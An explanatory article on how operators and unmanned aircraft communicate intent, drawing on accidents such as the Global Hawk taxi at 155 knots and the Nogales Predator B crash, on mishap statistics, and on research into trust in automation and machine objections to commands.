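# Communicating intent between operators and unmanned systems: shared understanding, trust and machine objections

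## What does it mean for an operator and an unmanned system to understand each other's intent?

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no one aboard, such as an aircraft, a submersible or a ground robot. The person responsible for directing it, the operator, works remotely through a control station, which consists of the displays, controls and software that send commands and return information. Early unmanned systems needed continuous steering. Many now follow a stored plan or choose some of their own actions, and the operator's work has shifted towards setting tasks and monitoring how the machine carries them out. Each therefore needs some understanding of the other's intent, meaning what it is trying to achieve and the limits on how it may do so. The subject draws on aviation safety, robotics, decision theory and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment). Some of the most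 instructive cases are accidents in which the machine followed its instructions.

### A taxi speed of 155 knots

On December 6, 1999, a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, cut short a mission because of a temperature problem in its electronics compartment. It landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the crew on the ground ordered it to taxi. The mission plan set a speed of 155 knots, about 180 miles per hour, for that leg. The aircraft accelerated until it could no longer make a turn, then ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* (2000) reported damage of $5.3 million.

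The date is reliable, since *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the programme, gives the same one. The accounts differ on the diversion. Kevin Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, writes that the aircraft landed at a preprogrammed alternate airport. The RAND study reports that it returned early to Edwards, where heavy air traffic forced it onto a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxi. The magazine also places the landing at Edwards, so the aircraft probably changed plans without changing airports.

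The fault lay in the software that prepares missions before take-off. A Global Hawk plan is a chain of waypoints, stored positions with an altitude for each and a speed for the leg between them. According to *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), the software handled descents by assigning 155 knots to any leg whose two waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount. This rule is sensible in the air, but the developers had not anticipated that two taxi waypoints could differ by that much. The contingency route contained such a pair, so the software set a taxi speed of 155 knots. According to *Innovative Development*, nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency.

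Some people knew that the software was troublesome and the planning process strained, but the crew who gave the order to taxi did not know about the 155 knots. The president of the accident board, Colonel James Heald, blamed "a combination of known software problems" between the Air Force's general planning system and the module specific to the aircraft, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force squadron that did much of the planning was overworked and said afterwards that it had expected a planning breakdown.

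Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, calls the cause a "software bug". Two years later he describes the same software as "performing as designed". Both descriptions are correct by different standards, because the rule worked as written but did not achieve its purpose. The later wording is more useful. "Bug" suggests that someone should repair a line of code, whereas Williams argues in 2006 that developers cannot predict every contingency, so a machine can follow its design exactly and still surprise everyone involved.

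### Command, goal, limits and beliefs

The case is clearer if we distinguish the literal command, the goal behind it, the unstated limits on it, and what each side believes about the world.

The planning software set the taxi speed well before the flight, and the crew later gave the order to begin taxiing. The Air Force combined the two when it said that the aircraft was "mistakenly commanded to taxi at 155 knots", in the wording of Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*, but no person had decided on that speed for that leg. The goal was to get the aircraft off the runway for servicing. The aircraft also had to stay on the pavement and go slowly enough to make the next turn, limits so obvious that nobody would state them to a human pilot.

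The crew had no reason to think the plan held anything other than an ordinary taxi speed. A machine's beliefs, as the term is used here, are only its stored values and the assumptions built into its rules. One assumption behind the 155-knot rule was that a difference in altitude between waypoints means the aircraft is flying.

So the aircraft had the full command, but it had no working representation of the taxi leg's purpose and no effective limit on ground speed. Otherwise, the plan could not have sent it down a taxi route at 155 knots. The crew knew the goal and the limits but not the commanded speed, which their tools made easy to miss. In 2004 Williams cited an analysis which found that Global Hawk operators did not closely monitor the planning software, and that the aircraft's status reports came in hexadecimal code with no indication of trends.

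An accident the following year shows why it matters which of the four has gone wrong. In November 2000 a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter of the US Navy, was hovering at 500 feet when it received the command to land. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, and its radar altimeter read two feet. The helicopter descended two feet, and its control system registered a landing and shut down the engine. The command was correct, the goal was clear, and the limit that the engine stop only after touchdown was reasonable, but the system's belief about its altitude was false. A richer model of the operator's wishes would not have helped, though a second source of altitude might have. The Global Hawk case is nearly the reverse, since accounts of its taxi accident mention no sensor fault.

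*Navigating Team Cognition* (Carraway, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar separation in Goal Terrain, a shared map of a plan that people and machines could both consult and amend. It would record goals and subgoals, constraints such as time, and expectations such as the weather forecast, then track where events depart from expectation. In the paper's example, one person, two ground robots and an unmanned aircraft search a road for a suspicious package before a convoy arrives. The goal is a clear road, one constraint keeps the person at a safe distance, and the expectation is a single package. If several turn up, the expectation has failed but the goal and the constraint still stand, so the system would offer alternatives such as slowing the convoy or calling for more help. The command "search for the package" alone would give no guidance at that point. Goal Terrain's designers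 have yet to test it, so it shows what a machine might need to represent, but not whether operators would do better with it.

### From hand steering to delegated goals

How much a machine needs to understand of the operator's intent depends on how much the operator leaves to it. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied this question for undersea vehicles in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Leaving part of the control to a machine is usually called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as one or more people setting the initial conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means repeatedly measuring what the vehicle is doing, comparing that with what it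 should be doing and correcting the difference, without waiting for a person.

Operators can control an unmanned aircraft in several ways that fall between using a joystick and setting a mission plan. Williams (2007), in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, surveyed 15 unmanned aircraft systems from nine manufacturers and sorted them by the quantity that the pilot commands. These quantities form a chain, linked largely by integration over time. Moving the ailerons produces roll acceleration, which accumulates into roll rate and then into bank angle. Bank angle sets the rate of turn, which accumulates into a heading, and heading, with speed and wind, accumulates into a position. An operator can command any quantity in this chain. The automation then handles everything before that quantity, and the operator has to manage everything after it. The first four rows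 below follow Williams's survey, and the last extends the scale to goals.

| What the operator commands | What the operator still has to work out | What the machine works out |
|---|---|---|
| Control surfaces, by joystick | Everything from attitude to route | Almost nothing |
| Bank angle and vertical speed | When to level off and when to stop turning | How to move the surfaces |
| Heading and altitude | The sequence of headings that leads to the destination | Bank, turn and climb |
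| Waypoints | The route, with its altitudes and speeds | How to fly each leg |
| A goal | The result wanted and the limits on reaching it | The route and the actions |

Every system in the survey offered waypoint control, and those that also offered direct control of the flight control surfaces used it only for take-off and landing. Each step from direct control toward waypoint control saves the operator effort but removes options. For example, a pilot who commands an altitude instead of a vertical speed no longer has to watch the altimeter to stop at the right height, but can't choose the rate of climb.

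Commanding at a higher level also lets the automation enforce some safety limits. If the pilot commands bank angle, the automation can keep the aircraft from exceeding a safe bank, which is called envelope protection. But this protects only against the dangers its designers had in mind, mainly those of flight. The Global Hawk was near the top of the scale, yet its flight limits could not catch an absurd taxi speed of 155 knots, because that speed was normal for it in a descent.

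More automation does not always mean less work. Williams recounts a 1991 study by Wiener and colleagues in which airline crews had to change their flight plan. Crews of the more automated MD-88 reported a higher workload than crews of the older DC-9, took longer, and talked twice as much during the abnormal period, though both groups finished safely. DC-9 captains typically gave an instruction and the first officer replied, whereas MD-88 captains typically asked a question.

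At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings warned against numbering these arrangements and speaking of a "level five" system. She said that students who hear of a level five set out to design to it, even though a single mission mixes several levels, depending on the task and the phase of flight. Even a single taxi leg can combine two kinds of control. The Global Hawk's crew gave a simple order to move, but the speed came from a plan made long before.

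Combat aviation now has an example of the bottom row of the table. In October 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reported the first time an F-22 pilot had controlled an FQ-44 from the fighter's own cockpit. The FQ-44 belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, a US effort to build autonomous aircraft that fly with crewed fighters and take direction from them. The pilot gave it "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Such directives specify less than a list of waypoints does, so the aircraft has to work out the rest. Supervisory control still depends on human decisions and is vulnerable to mistakes in them, as Sheridan and Hennessy observed in 1984.

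### Two directions of communication

Here, "understanding" means behaving correctly on the basis of a model of the other side. The machine has a model of what the operator wants, and the operator has a model of what the machine will do. This definition doesn't assume that machines have minds. Researchers disagree about whether machines can have situation awareness, a related term for perceiving what is going on, grasping what it means and projecting what comes next. Carraway and colleagues point out that people need to see the relevant information either way.

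An operator has to give the machine the goal and any limits it could not work out for itself, and the machine has to show the operator what it is about to do and the assumptions behind it. Williams proposed a remedy for each direction in 2006. The first is automation flexible enough to respond sensibly to events that nobody planned for, which a machine can hardly manage without some representation of the goal. The second is to keep the pilot better informed of what the aircraft is going to do. Williams adds that this works only if the pilot can step in, and that people who watch automation become worse at noticing its errors and at taking over. The information also has to arrive early enough to act on. The Global Hawk left the runway too quickly for its handlers to stop it, so a display of its actual speed would have come too late. They needed to see the planned speed before they gave the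 order.

More than twenty years later, another Global Hawk crashed after a failure of communication from machine to operator. In August 2021 a workstation locked up, and the aircraft headed home to Grand Forks Air Force Base, North Dakota, on a preprogrammed route. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2022), a second pilot regained contact and sent a command that overrode the aircraft's planned altitude, when the situation called for a new flight route. The aircraft reached the final approach about 4,000 feet too high. Neither that pilot nor the instructor alongside knew this, or knew that the aircraft's logic for a missed approach required them to start a new route at that stage. It overshot the base and crashed in a field. The investigators blamed the pilot's choice of command and the instructor's failure to correct it. That is fair but incomplete,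 because both people misunderstood what the aircraft would do next.

More information alone will not fix this. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, says mental load is already overwhelming operators and argues that directing the new aircraft must become "largely intuitive". The operator needs the few facts that bear on the next decision, partly because calibrated trust depends on them. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand.

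An objection, a machine's statement that an instruction seems mistaken, requires understanding in both directions. The machine needs enough information about the operator's goal and limits to detect that the command conflicts with them, and a useful objection must give the operator something to check. Before the Global Hawk moved, a useful objection might have read: "Planned speed for this taxi leg is 155 knots, too fast for the next turn. Confirm or change." That would have shown the missing number to the people who knew what it should have been.

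The same mechanism can produce false objections. If someone had ordered the Fire Scout to fly off at speed from its 500-foot hover, a machine that took its height to be two feet would have had good reason to object, even though the order was sound. The operator would then have had to work out, from a message on a screen, whether they or the machine had the altitude wrong.

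## Why does human error persist after the pilot leaves the cockpit?

Single accidents cannot show how often human error brings down unmanned aircraft. The US armed forces have the longest records, having flown such aircraft since the 1980s. Those records leave little doubt that human error persisted after the pilot left the cockpit, but for most of the early types, equipment failed at least as often as people did.

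### The early military records

In 2004 Williams asked the safety centres of the Army, Navy and Air Force for everything they had on unmanned aircraft accidents. The Army's database held 74 accidents between March 1989 and April 2004, of which 56 involved two reconnaissance aircraft, the Hunter and the Shadow. The Navy listed 239 mishaps from 1986 to 2002 involving the Pioneer, a small aircraft that can land on a ship by flying into a net. The Air Force published only summaries of its most serious mishaps, of which there were 15 between December 1999 and December 2003, 12 involving the Predator and three the Global Hawk.

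Williams first assigned each accident to one or more broad categories: human factors, maintenance, aircraft failure or unknown. Williams then divided the human-factors accidents by issue, such as poor displays, weak alarms or a skipped procedure. Mechanics' mistakes counted as maintenance because mechanics are not part of the flight crew, so the human-factors column below leaves out some human error.

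| Aircraft | Accidents | Human factors involved | Failure of the aircraft involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) |
| Shadow | 24 | 5 (21%) | 16 (67%), including 6 failures of the automatic landing system |
| Pioneer | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) |
| Predator | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |

Human factors clearly outweighed equipment only for the Predator. Part of the explanation is that builders of cheap aircraft had economised on parts, using wooden propellers and less watertight sealing. Small wings also cope badly with weather. A tenth of an inch of ice on a Pioneer's wings is equivalent to an inch on a Boeing 747's, according to a Defense Department study that Williams quotes.

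Williams chose not to combine the aircraft types because their controls differ so much. Combining them would put human factors in about 31 per cent of accidents, but the Pioneer had more than three quarters of all the accidents counted.

The records are also thin. Until shortly before 2004, the Army and Navy classed these machines as vehicles rather than aircraft and did not investigate their accidents in detail, so many entries were a single sentence long. The Air Force investigated thoroughly but did not share its full reports. Someone writing one sentence about a crash is probably more likely to mention a failed engine than a confusing screen, so the low figures for the Pioneer and Shadow may understate the part people played. The Predator's high figure is based on 12 costly accidents.

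Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, studied a fuller set of Predator accidents, covering all 95 mishaps and safety incidents reported to the Air Force Safety Center in fiscal years 1997 to 2005. They coded each one with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which traces an accident from the crew's action back to working conditions, supervision and the organisation. They were looking for recurring chains of causes, on the theory that accidents fall into patterns. They also reported a loss rate of 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours for the five years to 2005, compared with 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack aircraft. This comparison puts the Predator at a disadvantage because it was a new design and the other two were mature.

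Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues observed that reviewers had assigned different causes to Predator mishaps. Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist working with the Air Force, later reported that equipment had been the main factor in the data for 1997 to 2006, but that human error accounted for 83 per cent of more recent mishaps, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. More reliable engines can raise the share of mishaps due to human error, but better equipment cannot be the whole explanation, because the magazine reported that the mishap rate was also rising.

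### What more recent figures add

In the 2010s, unmanned aircraft still had six times the mishap rate of crewed ones, according to Air Force data that the engineer Mica Endsley presented at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018). Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) counted 271 mishaps in the three most serious classes from fiscal 2011 to 2017. The yearly total averaged about 39 and ranged from 30 to 49 with no trend, but we can't tell whether flying became safer without knowing the flight hours.

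Later rates are harder to find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* reported that the Air Force last updated its public mishap data on the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, for fiscal 2021. The article counted at least 12 further mishaps since October 2022. Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reported that the rate of severe accidents rose 55 per cent between fiscal 2020 and 2024, but that figure covers military aircraft generally. The damage threshold for a Class A mishap, the most severe category, has also risen, from $1 million when Williams wrote to $2.5 million now.

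Recent studies find human factors in roughly half of accidents to larger unmanned aircraft. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Over a decade of UAV incidents*, examined 77 accidents to medium and large unmanned aircraft over 12 years, drawn from nine investigating organisations, and found a human factor in 42. Many were decision errors, in which someone makes a poor choice and carries it out as intended. These errors tended to occur alongside problems with the technology and the operator's mental state, which suggests that the equipment contributed to many of the bad decisions.

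Accidents involving small drones look different. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* (El Safany and Bromfield, 2025) covers 64 British accident reports from 2015 to 2021, nearly all of them losses of control in flight. Errors of design and manufacture were the leading cause, with 22 events. Nobody attempted a recovery in 35 events. The median operator had 38 hours of flying experience, and 62 per cent of the accidents happened to people with fewer than 20 hours on the type of drone involved. The reports cannot show whether inexperience made accidents more likely, because they do not include equally inexperienced operators who flew without trouble.

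Mistakes also spoil flights that end safely. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, logged 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. None wrecked an aircraft, but four missions failed, 27 delivered late or degraded data, and only three were free of error. The errors were split almost evenly between autonomous flight (26) and manual flight (25), but they differed in kind. Manual flights had 12 skill errors and 13 procedural errors, while autonomous flights had 4 and 22.

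That contrast is limited evidence, because most of the procedural errors concerned labelling and checking data, which no autopilot does, and the teams flew more of their autonomous missions towards the end, when they were more tired. Still, it fits the larger record, in which automation removes some mistakes at the controls but leaves many others.

### Lost senses, late pictures and reversed controls

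A pilot on board feels turbulence, smells smoke and hears the rush of air in a dive. A remote pilot may not even know that the aircraft is flying through hail, as the human factors researcher Alan Hobbs points out in Marchbank's *The unseen hand*. Remote pilots depend on instruments and cameras, and Predator pilots took off and landed using a camera that showed only 30 degrees of the view ahead.

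The operator also sees the aircraft's response late. A command sent through a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometres up and down, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. The image of the response takes about as long to return, and processing adds more delay. An operator who makes a second correction before seeing the effect of the first can easily overcorrect, particularly close to the ground. For the Predator, the Air Force usually had a crew near the runway take off and land by direct radio, while a distant crew flew the rest of the flight. This avoids the worst of the delay but requires a handover, the transfer of control from one operator or control station to another.

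An external pilot steered the Hunter and Pioneer unmanned aircraft by eye from beside the runway, using a controller much like those sold to model-aircraft hobbyists. Moving the stick left sent the aircraft to the pilot's left as it flew away, but to the pilot's right as it came back to land. Landing errors figured in 7 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 46 of the Pioneer's 68, and Williams attributes the difficulty of landing at least partly to this reversal.

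The Shadow did not need an external pilot because a launcher put it into the air and an automatic system landed it. This eliminated external pilot errors, but the landing system failed in 6 of the 24 Shadow accidents.

### Commands that nobody meant to send

Remote crews mostly fly using menus, knobs and stored routes, and Williams writes that such aircraft are not "flown" but "commanded". A slip therefore takes the form of a valid command. One Predator pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's working memory during flight. The sequence of function keys that controlled a Predator's lights was also almost the same as the one that cut its engine, whereas a light switch and a fuel lever in a cockpit feel different to the hand.

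Handovers add another risk because the receiving control station has its own settings. During one Predator handover, the crew performed the checklist steps out of order and switched off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable, so it dived and crashed.

In the Shadow accident, a landing system failure damaged one aircraft, and the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. The antenna was also damaged, so the command never arrived and remained pending in the control station's software, which had received no acknowledgement. The same station then took control of a second Shadow that was approaching to land. As soon as the link was up, the station sent the pending command to the second aircraft, which stopped its engine and crashed.

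The crew had given a correct command to the right aircraft, but the command remained pending after the situation it was meant for had passed, and the software had evidently not tied it to that aircraft. Williams classified the accident as both a procedural error, because the crew had not completed the handover checklist, and a display problem, because nothing showed clearly that the command was still pending. The crew therefore had to rely on the checklist to guard against a problem they could not easily see.

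### The lever at Nogales

The best-documented handover accident happened on April 25, 2006. A Predator B, as the MQ-9 is called in civil use, was patrolling the Mexican border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. A pilot from its maker, General Atomics, flew it from a control station at an airfield in Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for flying and one for the camera, and each had a lever whose function depended on which console was in command. On the flying console, pushing the lever forward opened the fuel valve and moving it to the middle closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally stood in the middle.

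The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) how the aircraft crashed at about 3:50 in the morning. The flying console had frozen, and the pilot switched control to the camera console. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles first, but the pilot, who later admitted being in a hurry, did not use it. The camera console's lever was in the middle position, so the transfer closed the fuel valve.

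The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why. The camera console did not normally display engine data on its main screen, and the station used the same warning tone for every fault. The pilot and a technician thought this console had frozen too, so they cut the radio link. This should have triggered the aircraft's stored lost-link routine, in which it climbs to 15,000 feet and flies a set course until someone regains contact.

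The aircraft began the routine but could not climb without an engine. To save its battery, it had already shut off its satellite link and the transponder that air traffic controllers used to track it. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The recorded data showed that the second console had been working all along. If the pilot had recognised the engine failure quickly, a restart should have been possible.

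The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist as the probable cause, together with the absence of the flight instructor who should have been in the room. *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, Aviation Accident Summaries' copy of the board's accident brief, gives background that makes "pilot error" look like an incomplete description. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match, and 27 on the Predator B. Training records showed that the pilot had not completed the airborne handover exercise. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, twice that day before take-off, and nobody had found out why. When the flying console would not connect that afternoon, a technician swapped processor cards between the two consoles because there were very few spare parts.

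There had also been a warning before Nogales. In July 2004, the engine of a closely related aircraft, an Altair flown for the Coast Guard, stopped when its crew switched control positions. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. In December 2004, sixteen months before Nogales, Williams's review described what appears to be the same event.

### Mistakes made before take-off

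In a crewed aircraft, the pilot is the last person who can notice a mechanic's or programmer's mistake. Remote crews are still responsible for noticing such mistakes but have less information. The Global Hawk's crew gave a routine order to taxi but could not see the speed that planning software had set.

The Fire Scout's crew were in a similar position on November 4, 2000. Their order to land was sound, but a false altimeter reading caused the aircraft to shut down its engine at 498 feet when it received the order. Williams notes that the control system performed as designed, and investigators traced the accident to human error during ground handling, which had damaged the antennas.

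On the Shadow, by contrast, a person orders the engine to stop after an outside observer reports that the aircraft has landed. Either arrangement can fail. The Fire Scout's automatic shutdown did not depend on an observer, so no observer was there to contradict it. The Shadow's manual command was still pending when a different aircraft connected.

The most recent case has the least public information. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, a prototype in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, crashed shortly after take-off in California. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an "autopilot miscalculation" of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The weight determines how much lift the aircraft needs, and the centre of gravity, its balance point, determines how sharply the nose responds when the control surfaces move. If an autopilot has the wrong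 values, its steadying corrections can be too strong or too weak.

Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reports that the Air Force took part in the investigation and that flights resumed within seven weeks, after a software change. Neither account attributes any error to an operator or explains whether the miscalculation came from a faulty formula, a bad sensor or a figure that someone typed in. In a broad sense a person probably erred, because people wrote and approved the software, but that is true of almost any machine that fails.

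### Out of the loop

People who supervise automation tend to miss necessary information even when it is on the screen. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone who only watches a process loses track of its state and is then slow to take over. Endsley told the National Academies workshop that decades of research indicates that adding automation, and making it more reliable, makes its supervisors less likely to know what they need to know when it fails. People have little reason to check a system that nearly always works, and they get little practice working without it.

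Hobbs also says in Marchbank's article that people monitor poorly when little is happening, and that an emergency can then startle them out of monotony. Taking over may also be slow for mechanical reasons. Early Predator pilots could not override the autopilot with the flight controls. They had to go through four menus to switch it off, which took about seven seconds, and the main flight display did not show whether the autopilot was on.

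Being aboard the aircraft does not prevent human error. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025) cites Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed in 2009 after its pilots, trusting the automation, failed to detect a faulty altimeter in time. The Fire Scout's altimeter also failed, but its crew had no cockpit to look out of.

The same paper reports an experiment on what happens when automation fails and people have to take over its work. Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University gave 20 students a computer simulation with four tasks: keeping a crosshair on a target with a joystick, responding to warning lights and gauges, retuning radios on request, and balancing fuel between tanks. The students always did the joystick task by hand, while automation handled the other three until the researchers made it fail.

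In each six-minute trial with failures, one, two or all three of the automated tasks stopped working for one, two or three periods of a minute each. Every student completed all nine combinations and one trial without failures, and rated their workload and their trust in the automation after each trial. The researchers analysed data from 19 of the 20 students.

Joystick tracking got worse and reported workload rose as failures became more frequent or more extensive. The largest of these effects was on trust, which fell when more tasks failed. That effect scored 0.51 on Kendall's W, which measures how consistently people respond to a change in conditions on a scale from 0 to 1, while the effects on tracking and workload scored between 0.27 and 0.40. A single one-minute failure measurably lowered trust, but a second and third made no detectable further difference. Trust also fell when the number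 of failed tasks rose from one to two, but not when it rose from two to three.

That plateau could matter for designing machine objections, since it suggests that a few early failures may cause most of the loss of trust. But with 19 students, the study could have missed a small further decline. The tasks also always failed in the same order, so it is unclear whether trust fell because two tasks had failed or because the second was the radio task, which required longer attention than a warning light.

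The researchers also concluded that failures raise workload by lowering trust. Their statistics fit that explanation, but the students rated both trust and workload after each trial, so harder work may just as well have lowered their trust.

Unexpectedly, failures had no significant effect on situation awareness, which the researchers tested by freezing the screen and asking questions about it. They suspect that the short, unconnected tasks left little for awareness to build on. The experiment is also limited as evidence on the out-of-the-loop problem, because the students were never idle. They were already overloaded when they received extra work, and they were in a quiet room, knowing it would last minutes. The experiment did not test the opposite difficulty, having too little to do, which a crew faces in the fourteenth hour of a patrol.

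### Which accidents better exchange of intent could have caught

A short message before the transfer, such as "Taking control will close the fuel valve," would probably have prevented the crash at Nogales. The console had the lever's position, and the pilot knew that the engine should keep running. Engineers later proposed blocking the transfer when the lever positions don't match. Both measures compare what the machine is about to do with what the operator obviously wants.

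The Shadow case belongs in the same group. A list of pending commands, with the aircraft each was meant for, would have let the crew cancel the old order before taking over the second aircraft. Williams argued at the time that a crew receiving an aircraft should know which commands will go to it once they have control. The Predator's erased memory and mistaken engine shutdown also look preventable. A machine needs hardly any knowledge of the mission to question such commands in flight. It should question them rather than simply block them, because shutting down the engine can be the right choice in an engine fire.

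The Fire Scout case is harder to judge. The aircraft had interpreted the order correctly and, according to its own altimeter, had carried it out. An announcement that it had landed and was about to stop its engine could have saved it, but only if someone who knew its real height was watching and the engine kept running until they answered. A message sent at the moment of shutdown would have been useless because the aircraft was still 498 feet up.

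Most of the early human-factors accidents did not come from misunderstood intent. By Williams's counts, 63 of the 83 human-factors accidents to Hunters and Pioneers involved take-off and landing errors. The pilot's purpose was clear, and a steering error a few feet above the runway leaves no time to discuss it. Removing the reversed controls addresses the problem more directly.

Going by the published account, an exchange of intent also could not have caught the YFQ-42A error. If the wrong weight or balance figure existed before take-off, a crew might have spotted it on a display and compared it with the known load. If the error arose in the autopilot's calculations after take-off, the crew would have had nothing to check. The aircraft could not have objected either, because its own figures were wrong.

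Some losses involve no misunderstanding. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that a damaged wire shut down the fuel system of an MQ-9 over the Middle East in August 2025. The crew, in South Dakota, tried twice to restart the engine and glided the aircraft for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing. Investigators found that the crew could not have saved it once the fuel system had failed.

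## Why does trust depend on each side knowing what the other is trying to do?

At Nogales, the consoles had frozen so often that the crew mistook the effects of a closed fuel valve for another freeze. The record of failures was accurate, but it led the crew to misdiagnose a new problem.

An operator who trusts a machine because of its good record can still misjudge it when it does something new. The record shows how often the machine has worked, but to interpret new behavior, the operator also needs to know what the machine is trying to do.

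### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. Researchers still use this definition. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may use one they distrust because they are too busy to fly by hand.

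Lee and See group the grounds for trust under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The Global Hawk had landed safely just before its taxi accident, so its performance gave the crew no cause for concern. Someone who knew the planning software's rule for setting speeds (process), or knew that it was meant to manage descents (purpose), would have had a reason to check the taxi speed.

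According to Lee and See, trust is more robust when it has several grounds, and trust based on understanding an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. They take the second point from research on close relationships between people, so it may not carry over to machines, which have no motives in that sense. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, repeat Lee and See's caution that people who credit automation with good intentions are really judging its designer.

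People can also misread a machine's purpose. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it had grown attached to the sergeant, when its software was only giving extra weight to familiar data. The supposed attachment would then give them no reason to trust the vehicle in an emergency.

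### Misuse and disuse

When people trust a machine more than its abilities justify, they tend to rely on it where they should not, which researchers call misuse. Too little trust tends to make them reject useful help, which is called disuse. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automatic navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill workers rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

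On April 2, 2003, a US Patriot missile system in Iraq misidentified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. Investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Misunderstanding what the system would do next may also have contributed, since an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

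Konaev and colleagues also describe an experiment with 25 pilots in a flight simulator. An automated alert warned of an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal, and all 25 shut the engine down. They also missed 55 per cent of the automation's other failures, such as a wrongly loaded altitude, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice these failures. The missed failures are probably better evidence of misuse than the shutdowns, because shutting down an engine that may be on fire is a defensible precaution.

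Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do. They cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. This result suggests that trusting personalities are not to blame for misuse.

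An operator's trust can also match a machine's average reliability but be wrong in a particular case. Lee and See therefore consider how specific trust is, meaning how much it varies between the machine's functions and with moment-to-moment changes in its condition. An operator with specific trust might rely on a Global Hawk to fly a descent but check any speed it had stored for moving on the ground.

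### An unplanned turn

An invented example shows what a stated reason can add to a reliability record. An unmanned aircraft makes a turn that is not in its plan. Going by its record, the operator had put the chance of a fault at 5 per cent. A faulty aircraft would make such a turn with probability 0.5, and a healthy one with probability 0.05, perhaps to avoid a storm. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a fault after the turn:

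(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.025 ÷ 0.0725 ≈ 34 per cent

The control station then displays the reason "Turning to avoid storm ahead." Suppose a healthy aircraft would give a reason like this after 90 per cent of such turns and a faulty one after 10 per cent. When we multiply the healthy term by 0.9 and the faulty term by 0.1, the chance of a fault drops to 0.0025 ÷ 0.04525, or about 6 per cent. The table shows the same calculation as counts over 4,000 imaginary occasions.

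| What the operator sees | Faulty aircraft | Healthy aircraft | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| An unplanned turn | 100 | 190 | 34% |
| The turn, with a reason | 10 | 171 | 6% |
| The turn, with no reason | 90 | 19 | 83% |
| The turn, with a reason, if faulty aircraft give one just as often | 90 | 171 | 34% |

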